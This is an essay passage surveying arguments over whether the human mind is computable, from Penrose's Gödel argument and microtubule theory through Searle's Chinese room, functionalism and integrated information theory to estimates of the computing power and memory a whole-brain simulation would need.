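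Lucas also defends the assumption that people are consistent. He notes that every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, whereas people don't assert just anything, and they withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict. This is a good reason to think that our reasoning is fairly reliable, but it isn't enough for us to know that our reasoning is consistent. As Lucas acknowledges, mathematicians once trusted the intuitive theory of sets, which turned out to contain a contradiction. A program could also output a favourable but qualified judgement of its own reliability, since Gödel's theorem limits only what the program can prove.

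Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first alternative but didn't think he could prove it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the assumptions about truth and provability that Lucas and his allies appear to need. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these assumptions, but results by the logicians Reinhardt and Carlson show that the first alternative alone does not.

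Feferman, a critic of the Gödel argument, thinks it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, yet he says the argument does nothing to strengthen his view.

### Penrose's new argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book, he first argues for a weaker conclusion than Lucas's: mathematicians don't find truths by following a program that they could know to be sound (to yield only true statements). Chalmers accepts this. But mathematicians might still follow a sound program without being able to know that it is sound.

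Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) grants that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Such a program would have to deal with mathematics beyond the reach of the standard axioms of set theory, and that skill was no use to our remote ancestors. He concludes that natural selection must have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which later also worked for mathematics. This may be right, but a general capacity could be computable too.

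Penrose adds that even if nobody could understand the finished program, people could know the learning procedure that produced it. AI researchers are in roughly this position with artificial neural networks. They know how they train a large language model, but they can't tell from the training procedure which of the model's answers will be false.

Penrose also has a second argument, which he complains almost all his critics overlooked. In it, "I am F" means that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans.

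1. Suppose that I am F. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Add the statement "I am F" to F and call the enlarged system F′. I have supposed that the statement is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains that supposition along with all my methods of proof. So F′ should be able to prove it.
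5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

This argument doesn't require anyone to inspect a huge program and certify it. Chalmers found no obvious flaw in it at first, but he eventually found one in the assumption that we know our own methods are sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself.

Suppose a reasoner is certain that her beliefs are consistent, and let S be the sentence "She does not believe S". If she believed S, she would know that she believed it, and so would contradict herself. She can therefore work out that if her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe S, and so S is true. Since she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that S is true. But now she believes S, so she has contradicted herself. This argument doesn't assume that she is a computer, so Penrose can't simply blame his contradiction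 on the supposition that a mathematician is a formal system.

Penrose replies that the problem comes from letting the reasoner judge any statement at all. His mathematicians certify only statements that a particular computation never stops, and S isn't a statement of that type. He imagines an oracle that correctly answers every question of this type and no others. The oracle can privately assume that its answers are sound without contradiction.

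The oracle is consistent, but Penrose's argument has to reason about soundness and about the statement "I am F", neither of which is a claim that some computation never stops. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences which themselves mention truth and provability. Such notions can lead to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. One can construct a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by using a feature that the paper describes as pathological.

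### Ideal mathematicians and real brains

Penrose's argument is about what mathematicians could establish in principle. He agrees that real mathematicians make mistakes, but says they can correct them by an ideal standard that no computation captures. A brain simulation, however, has to match a real mathematician, mistakes included. A program that did so would sometimes withdraw a claim. There may be no formal system that can generate the list of claims it never withdraws, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to that list.

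The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that everything a person ever says or does is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose answers that by this standard no observation could ever count against a physical theory, since a program can store any finite set of data. He is right that a stored list of answers explains nothing, and a list that could hold a conversation would be impossibly long, because it would need a reply to every possible sequence of questions. But Maudlin's objection shows that the Gödel argument can't rest on behaviour alone.

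In the same reply, Penrose said he didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the kind of easy, intelligent-sounding conversation he had given one in his book. Large language models now converse quite fluently, but he also predicted that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine that lacked understanding.

### Why ordinary quantum mechanics is not enough

If human understanding isn't computable and the brain produces it, the physics of the brain can't be entirely computable either. Existing quantum mechanics doesn't supply the uncomputable physics that this would require. It describes a system by numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible arrangement of the parts. When several arrangements have nonzero amplitudes at once, the system is in a superposition. Between measurements, the amplitudes change according to the Schrödinger equation, which a computer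 can solve as accurately as anyone wants for systems like those in a brain. A measurement then yields one arrangement at random, with a probability that the computer can calculate from that arrangement's amplitude.

Simulating a quantum system can take an enormous amount of computation. A system of n parts with two states each has 2^n amplitudes, which is about 10^15 for 50 parts. For 300 parts it is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the brain relied on large superpositions, an ordinary computer might never be able to simulate one in practice. A quantum computer could avoid much of this computation, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

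Quantum randomness doesn't put the mind beyond computers either. In Asia Times, Tennenbaum suggests that unpredictable quantum events may be linked across whole regions of the brain, and speculates that they play a role in free will. He cites no measurement of this. Even if he is right, a simulation could draw random numbers with the same probabilities. It might make different choices from the original brain, but, as with molecular noise, that wouldn't make it a worse copy.

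Penrose therefore needs a new theory. In textbook quantum mechanics a state changes smoothly between measurements and abruptly during them, and he thinks that these two rules don't really fit together. He proposes that superpositions collapse by themselves because of gravity. A mass in two places at once would bend space-time in two ways at once, and this arrangement would last for a time of roughly

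τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. Greater masses or displacements mean an earlier collapse. For a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, E would have to be about 4 × 10^−33 joules.

This formula contains nothing non-computable. Penrose thinks the non-computable part may lie in which arrangement results when the superposition collapses. In the closest existing model, though, that outcome is random, and he describes his reasons for expecting more than randomness as "admittedly far from conclusive". He says the full theory has yet to be discovered.

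Penrose's argument also requires a very strange physical theory. Gödel's argument also applies to a Turing machine with an oracle that identifies which programs stop, and to machines with ever stronger oracles. Penrose accepts that the missing physics must go beyond a whole hierarchy of these machines too.

### Microtubules

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the collapse takes place in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and act as tracks for transport inside them. Microtubules are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. In their theory, tubulins in thousands of neurons enter a shared superposition of shapes. When it collapses, the selected shapes alter the strengths of many synapses at once.

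In 1996, Penrose acknowledged that nobody had direct evidence that microtubules process information in the way Hameroff suggested, and that it wasn't clear how a superposition could extend from one neuron to another across a synapse. He also acknowledged that theoretical work indicated such processing required the tubulins to be arranged in an A-lattice, whereas other researchers had found that many microtubules, perhaps most, have a different arrangement.

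A further problem is that the brain is warm and wet, so water molecules and charged atoms constantly disturb any superposition. In effect, they record which arrangement the system is in, and the system then behaves as if it had been in one arrangement or another at random. Physicists call this decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that it would take about 10^−13 seconds in microtubules and as little as 10^−20 seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, and even the longer of these times is ten billion times shorter than one millisecond.

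Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition, with states separated by about the width of a microtubule, when the theory required much smaller separations. Their corrected estimate was 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, still at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the theory required. They reached tens of milliseconds by assuming that ordered water and layers of charge shield the microtubules. Most of the theory's plausibility depends on that shielding, which they inferred rather than measured in living neurons.

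Supporters now cite experiments. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Wiest and colleagues (2024) gave rats a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules, then exposed the animals to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. This is evidence that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism involves superpositions. Stabilising the tubes could, for example, change transport inside the neuron, which needs no quantum explanation.

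Babcock and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, studied light emission from tryptophan, an amino acid found in tubulin. They calculated that large regular networks of tryptophan should absorb and emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance. They also measured fluorescence and found that assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light they absorbed than separate tubulin units. So some quantum effects in large protein structures may persist at ordinary temperatures. But the team worked with proteins in solution and didn't test whether neurons use the effect.

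Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the accumulated evidence supports a quantum theory of consciousness based on microtubules. But neither of the 2024 experiments tested whether anything in the brain is non-computable. Penrose concedes that no experiment could test this directly. He compares non-computability to determinism, which physicists inferred from the mathematics of Newton's theory after testing the theory's other predictions. A non-computable theory of the brain would have to be tested the same way, and nobody has written one down yet. If someone found a long-lived superposition in a living neuron, the immediate implication would be that simulating the neuron might require far more computing power.

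## Would a simulated brain think, or only imitate thinking?

Penrose thinks that no computer could even simulate human understanding. The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer could simulate the whole brain, but he denied that the simulation would have a mind. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that computers can obviously simulate brains in the same sense that they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He infers this from the Church-Turing thesis, which doesn't establish it. But his argument that the simulation would have no mind doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is.

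### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a restaurant burns a man's hamburger and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Some AI researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's job himself:

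1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are just squiggles to him.
2. People pass in sheets of Chinese characters. A rule book in English tells him which characters to pass back, and he identifies them by their shapes alone.
3. The people outside call the sheets "stories" and "questions", and they call what he passes back "answers". The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
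4. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese.
5. So running the program isn't enough for understanding, either in him or in the computer.

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle gives the same argument as a short deduction. A program consists only of syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form. Minds have semantics, meaning that thoughts are about something. Syntax isn't enough for semantics, so no program is enough for a mind.

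The obvious reply is that the man is only one part of a system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system, including the rule book and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Searle's answer doesn't prove that the system fails to understand Chinese. A modern computer can run software that imitates an old one, and a program on the imitated machine may open files that none of the modern machine's own programs can read. In the same way, a man might carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding the language himself. Searle is right, though, that his critics only assert that the system understands.

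Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable, because a rule book that could imitate a person would be enormous. If the man simulated a brain of 86 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each, updating one synapse per second, he would need almost three million years to update them all once. Searle says speed is irrelevant, since doing the steps faster wouldn't give the symbols any meaning. He may be right, but it's hard to be confident about whether such a process would involve understanding just by imagining a man with some paper.

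### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Some AI researchers replied to Searle with an argument about brain simulation. Suppose the program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that denying that the program understands the story would mean denying that she does.

Searle first remarks that simulating the brain is an odd thing for AI researchers to suggest, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. A man follows instructions about which valves to open, and after he has opened the right ones, the answer in Chinese comes out at the other end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, even when taken together. He argues that the simulation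 copies the pattern of neurons firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

Searle allows that things other than brains could have the power to produce thought. He says a machine with artificial neurons sufficiently like ours could think, and so might Martians with green slime in their heads. He treats which other materials would work as an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he never identifies the power, so we can't check whether a particular machine has it.

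### A simulated storm and a simulated calculator

In his best-known comparison, Searle notes that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench us or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asks why anyone would then expect simulated understanding to be real understanding.

A commenter in a forum thread, *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, gives the standard reply that whether a simulation of something is also an example of it depends on the thing. A simulated hurricane doesn't get you wet, but a simulated calculator really does add and multiply, and you can play a game on a simulated Atari console.

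Functionalists hold that thinking is more like arithmetic than like rain. They define a mental state by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally causes and that makes one wince, worry and avoid what caused the injury in future. Anything with a state that plays this whole role is in pain, whatever it's made of. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough to play the role.

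Functionalists can accept that some convincing imitations have no mind. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that a giant table of stored answers could in principle behave exactly like a person. So they also require a machine to match the brain's internal organisation, so that disturbing a part of one has the same effects as disturbing the corresponding part of the other. An emulation, which reproduces internal causes, could meet this condition, but a program that had only learned to predict someone's answers probably wouldn't. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, calling something a simulation is no reason to deny that it's conscious, and a critic has to identify what is missing. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness is computational.

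### Does a wall run a word processor?

Searle has a second argument, which he says is separate from the Chinese room. Engineers choose to treat one voltage in a chip as 0 and another as 1, and they could have built the same computer from cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons. Searle infers that a physical process is a computation only relative to an observer who interprets it as one. On the textbook definition, he thinks, even the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If computation does depend on an observer, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer. And if minds were computations, whether you had a mind would seem to depend on how somebody chose to describe you.

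Chalmers answered this kind of argument in the 1990s by pointing out that a program also determines what would have happened if the input had been different. For example, a program for a lamp with one button might switch the lamp on if it's off and off if it's on. If the lamp starts off and someone presses the button twice, it goes from off to on to off. We could label three successive states of the wall's molecules "off", "on" and "off" to match this sequence. But according to the program, the lamp would have stayed on if nobody had pressed the button the second time. Nothing about the wall corresponds to this, because it has no button and we only labeled whatever its molecules happened to do.

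For more complicated programs, Chalmers also requires that separate parts of the object correspond to separate variables of the program and affect one another as the program specifies. A brain simulation has billions of variables, so a wall is extremely unlikely to meet this condition by accident.

Searle concedes that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks computation would still depend on an observer. A rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. This seems right about the labels 0 and 1. But each voltage in a chip causes the next one whatever anyone calls it, and a functionalist can say that the mind depends on this pattern of causes. Kanai and Ma take this approach when they require the states in a computation to actually affect how the machine behaves.

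### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

None of this gives us a positive reason to think that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious. By "conscious", philosophers usually mean that it feels like something to be that creature or machine. Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument of 1995 tries to supply the reason:

1. Replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves in the same way.
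2. Keep going until no neurons are left. The person still behaves in the same way, and still talks about colours and pains.
3. Suppose that this silicon person feels nothing. Then the experience must have either disappeared at one step or faded over many.
4. If it disappeared at one step, a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. That is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, then at some point the person had only a faint experience of a red apple, but sincerely called it vivid. They would be wrong about everything they felt, although their reasoning was otherwise perfectly normal. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too.
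6. So the silicon person is probably conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on biological material, the person's experience would change as the neurons disappeared, and people don't always notice when their experience changes. Block is right that the argument isn't a proof, but his objection has a substantial drawback, because it requires accepting that a clear-headed person could be almost completely wrong about what they are feeling at that moment.

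Other critics reject the first step. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a silicon part would inevitably behave a little differently from a living neuron, because metabolism, electric fields and fine timing affect what neurons do. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places.

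This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put silicon neurons into a living brain. A simulation could calculate how the nitric oxide spreads, though that would take more computing power. If exact replacements are impossible, we lose Chalmers's reason for thinking that the silicon person is conscious, but that doesn't mean we should think they aren't.

### Does consciousness require life?

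Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, tries to identify what Searle left unidentified. Seth, a neuroscientist, defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His case goes roughly like this:

1. Computers keep software separate from hardware, but brains have no such division. Neural activity changes the wiring and the chemistry, and these change the activity. Some spikes even seem to help a neuron prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals.
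2. The brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and what we perceive is its best guess about their causes. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body. They help to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits, and we experience them as emotions and moods.
3. This regulation goes all the way down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. A car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself.
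4. So consciousness may depend on a living thing's work of keeping itself going. A computer can simulate this work without doing any of it.

Seth links the second and third steps through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that persist keep themselves within a limited range of states. He acknowledges that its larger claims are controversial. He considers conscious machines unlikely on the present path but doesn't rule them out, and he thinks they would become more plausible if engineers made them more like brains or living things.

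The last step is the weak point, because feelings may well have evolved to help animals stay alive, but it doesn't follow that only living things can have them. Several published commentaries on Seth's article question this part of his case. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* mentions hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of. Even a sympathetic commentator, Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is probably a mistake.

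Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a compromise in 2025, which they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but argue that brains do it differently from digital computers. Brains mix discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes, and nobody can cleanly separate the large-scale computation from the small-scale chemistry, partly because this arrangement evolved to save energy. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, but that a machine of a different physical kind might be. A digital computer could still approximate the continuous changes, as it did with the model neuron's voltage, so Milinkovic and Aru would have to show why a close approximation isn't enough for consciousness.

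### A theory on which the wiring matters

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, but for a reason unrelated to life. According to the theory, a thing is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this.

A rough illustration is a pair of units, A and B, that are each on or off. At every time step, each copies the other's previous state. If you know the state of both, you can predict the pair's next state exactly. But knowing only A's state doesn't help you predict what A will do next, and the same is true of B. So the pair has a kind of order that neither unit has alone.

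When an ordinary computer simulates the pair, two memory cells hold the states of A and B, but they never act on each other directly. The processor reads one, then the other, and writes the results back. The theory applies to these physical parts and ignores what they represent. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch suspect that a computer would divide into many tiny groups with low Φ, because each of its switches connects to only a few others. This would be true of any program, even a perfect simulation of a human brain. They compare the simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

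Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a simple system of on-off units with a basic computer that reproduced everything it did. They found that integrated information theory doesn't assign the two the same experience. The material doesn't matter under the theory, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are.

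This limits the gradual-replacement argument. If someone replaces each neuron with its own silicon device and keeps the same connections, the result is a silicon brain that the theory could count as conscious. The theory would imply that the experience had gone only if someone then replaced all the devices with one computer running a program. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations of the replacement story against the theory, because the person would go on describing their experiences exactly as before, even when the theory implied they had none.

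The theory is also very hard to test. For any network with feedback loops, we can build a network without loops that gives the same outputs over any limited period. According to the theory, the first network is conscious and the second is not. A person's reports about their experience are outputs too, so no experiment that relies only on reports could confirm this difference. The theory's supporters answer that we can test it on human brains, which we know to be conscious, and then apply it to machines. That seems reasonable, but nobody could directly check the inference from brains to machines.

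### Which arguments are about what a machine can do?

Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument can still expect machines to do everything people do. Searle assumes the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and Findlay and colleagues also assume a computer that reproduces another system's function perfectly. Seth says that intelligence is broadly about doing, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be intelligent. If they're right, a machine might do a scientist's job without understanding or feeling anything.

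It also means that a machine's performance can't settle whether the machine is conscious, and experts disagree widely on that question. *AI and Consciousness* reports that Chalmers in 2023 put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at roughly one in four, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

A few of the biological arguments imply limits on performance. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a kind of biological naturalism according to which familiar computers can't achieve some crucial functional or behavioural sophistication. Seth also leaves open whether some forms of intelligence may depend on living material in ways that no adequate simulation could capture.

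The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues go furthest in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They argue that agency and thought aren't computational, because no set of rules can fully capture how living things tell what is relevant to them. In their view, an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but an animal in the wild must first work out which of the countless things around it matter. Things matter to it because it has to keep itself alive, and even a bacterium can tell what is relevant to it in this sense.

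They may be right that nobody could list in advance everything that might matter to an animal. But a program that learns doesn't need such a list, and it can change what it responds to as it gains experience. The argument also has the same difficulty as Landgrebe and Smith's. Even if no program could capture the ability completely, one might capture enough of it to cope as well as an animal does.

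Experiments could test Jaeger's view. Researchers could put a machine in surroundings its designers hadn't seen, without telling it what to look for, and change them in ways nobody had planned for. They could then compare how well the machine coped with how well an animal did, given the same senses and the same time to learn. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counted as coping, because otherwise a critic could say of any success that someone had secretly defined the problem for the machine. If machines kept failing such tests despite large improvements elsewhere, Jaeger's view would become more plausible.

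The claim that silicon can't do a neuron's job is easier to test. Experimenters could record a living neuron while varying its input, its energy supply and the nitric oxide around it, then check whether a model predicts its spikes about as well as the neuron's own earlier trials do. Seth describes a related test for larger groups of neurons, in which researchers measure whether knowing the small-scale details improves predictions of the large-scale activity. If it doesn't, a simulation can probably omit those details and still get the behaviour right; otherwise, modellers will have to include them, which will take more computation.

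## How much computing power would a brain simulation need?

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The range comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study. Zanichelli and colleagues still quoted it in 2025 because nobody knows how detailed a simulation has to be. Estimates of storage vary almost as much, from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits.

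The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^15 FLOP/s for a model in which each unit stands for the average activity of many neurons, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, and 10^22 for one with the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches and ion channels. Their estimate rises to 10^30 for a model that also tracks where groups of proteins are inside every cell.

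El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has a peak speed of about 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In theory, it could run the spiking network in real time. For each second of brain activity, the 10^22 model would take it more than an hour and a half, and the 10^30 model would take about 18,000 years. If the brain's work depends on the positions of individual proteins, Tennenbaum is right that simulating the brain is hopeless with anything like present computers.

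Simulating every atom would take even more computing power. Molecular dynamics programs can simulate single ion channels this way, but they typically cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, while a channel can take milliseconds to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect such programs to supply measurements for simpler models rather than simulate brains themselves.

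### Counting spikes at synapses

The best-known low estimate answers a slightly different question. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. That is a weaker requirement than emulating the brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. His main calculation multiplies three numbers:

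| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The number of operations per spike is the most debatable of the three. One operation is enough if a synapse only adds its strength to the receiving neuron's total. A hundred would also cover changes in the synapse's strength and some processing in the dendrites. Someone who thinks that slow chemistry inside the cell does much of the brain's computation would want a larger number, and would also object to counting only the moments when a spike arrives.

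Carlsmith checked the result against an argument from physics. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and a computer can match each step with about one operation, then matching the brain's performance takes no more than about 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but it is one reason he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough.

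The physical limit doesn't contradict the estimate of 10^30 for an emulation. A protein changes shape without calculating anything, but a computer may need an enormous number of operations to work out how it does so.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, about one modern AI chip could already do the arithmetic. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster can perform over 10^20 low-precision operations per second, or about 10^15 each. Carlsmith cautions that we can't infer from this when machines will match people. The right software may be very hard to create, and training it takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network, for example, used about 10^19 operations in training and about 10^10 to classify a picture. He also made the generous assumption that the computer would have all the memory it needed and could move data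 fast enough.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on how it models each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give operation counts based partly on a comparison that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which includes equations for ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

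Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives the figures in the table below. They are based on a round number of 1,000 operations per millisecond for Hodgkin-Huxley and the assumption that every compartment needs the same amount of computation. They leave out the synapses.

| Model neuron | Operations per millisecond | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
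| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,000 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 5,000 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, a thousand compartments | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^19 |

Modellers disagree about which level of detail in this table a simulation needs. Two to five compartments may be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect one another, but some researchers think a realistic model neuron needs hundreds.

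David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the complexity of a neuron in another way in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They fed random patterns of input spikes to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from rat cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict when the model neuron would spike. The networks needed five to eight layers to make good predictions at millisecond precision. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the membrane around them is already active, so that inputs close together on a branch strengthen one another. When they removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

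This makes it misleading to compare the brain's 86 billion neurons with the number of units in an AI system. It could also mean that a simulation needs a lot of computing power. Suppose that the network imitating each neuron has a million connection strengths, each requires two operations, and the network runs once per millisecond. A human brain would then need about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But the researchers were imitating one cell as closely as they could, and they were working from a model of that cell, not a living one. We don't know how much of this complexity a brain uses in its normal work, or whether a group of neurons would behave much the same if each one were a bit simpler.

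Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to simulate whole brains at two levels of detail. The simpler version uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and simple synapses. The more detailed one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. They conclude that a worm or fly brain would fit on one modern GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI). A mouse brain would probably need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain would need a very large one, close to the size of Colossus for the more detailed version. Both versions leave out neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and long-term changes in synapses, so even the more detailed simulation of a human brain couldn't form new memories. The estimates cover only the computation needed to run a finished model. Adjusting the model to match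 data from a real brain could take much more, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

### Why memory and communication are the bottleneck

A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses. If the computer stores nothing but each one's strength, as a 4-byte number, that comes to

10^14 × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^14 bytes = 400 terabytes

A top AI processor has about 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding these numbers would take about 1,400 of them. The computer must also store which neuron each synapse leads to and how long the spike takes to arrive. If that triples the storage to 12 bytes per synapse, the total is 1.2 petabytes, or about 4,200 processors. With 10^15 synapses, Carlsmith's upper figure, both totals would be ten times as large.

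Some existing machines have this much memory. El Capitan, for example, has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Accessing the data quickly is harder. When a model neuron spikes, the computer has to find its thousands of synapses, read their strengths, and add each strength to the total for a different receiving neuron. These totals are scattered around the memory, and fetching a number takes much longer than adding it, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

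Faster processors alone don't help much, because memory and communication between chips haven't kept pace. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years over roughly the past two decades. In each two-year period, the speed at which chips read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold, and the speed at which they send data to one another 1.4-fold. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

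Once the neurons are on different processors, spikes also have to travel between them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a simulation of 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message carried only 357 bytes, while the machine's links work best with several thousand bytes. Such messages would use about 4 per cent of the links' capacity if sent one at a time, so the team combined messages going the same way. They also made use of the several milliseconds a spike can take to travel along an axon. The simulation doesn't have to deliver the spike until that time has passed, so the processors can keep calculating while the message is on its way.

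Even so, the simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops (2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s), roughly 1 per cent of the hardware's theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The program ran up to 3.6 times as fast with the team's communication methods as with standard ones, which suggests that comparing FLOP/s alone can be misleading.

The research group AI Impacts tried to avoid the problem by measuring the brain in traversed edges per second, the rate at which a computer can follow links in a network. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* put the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14. The supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, at 2.3 × 10^13, so the brain was between about as fast as Sequoia and thirty times as fast. The estimate is rough, but this measure is much closer to what slows a simulation down.

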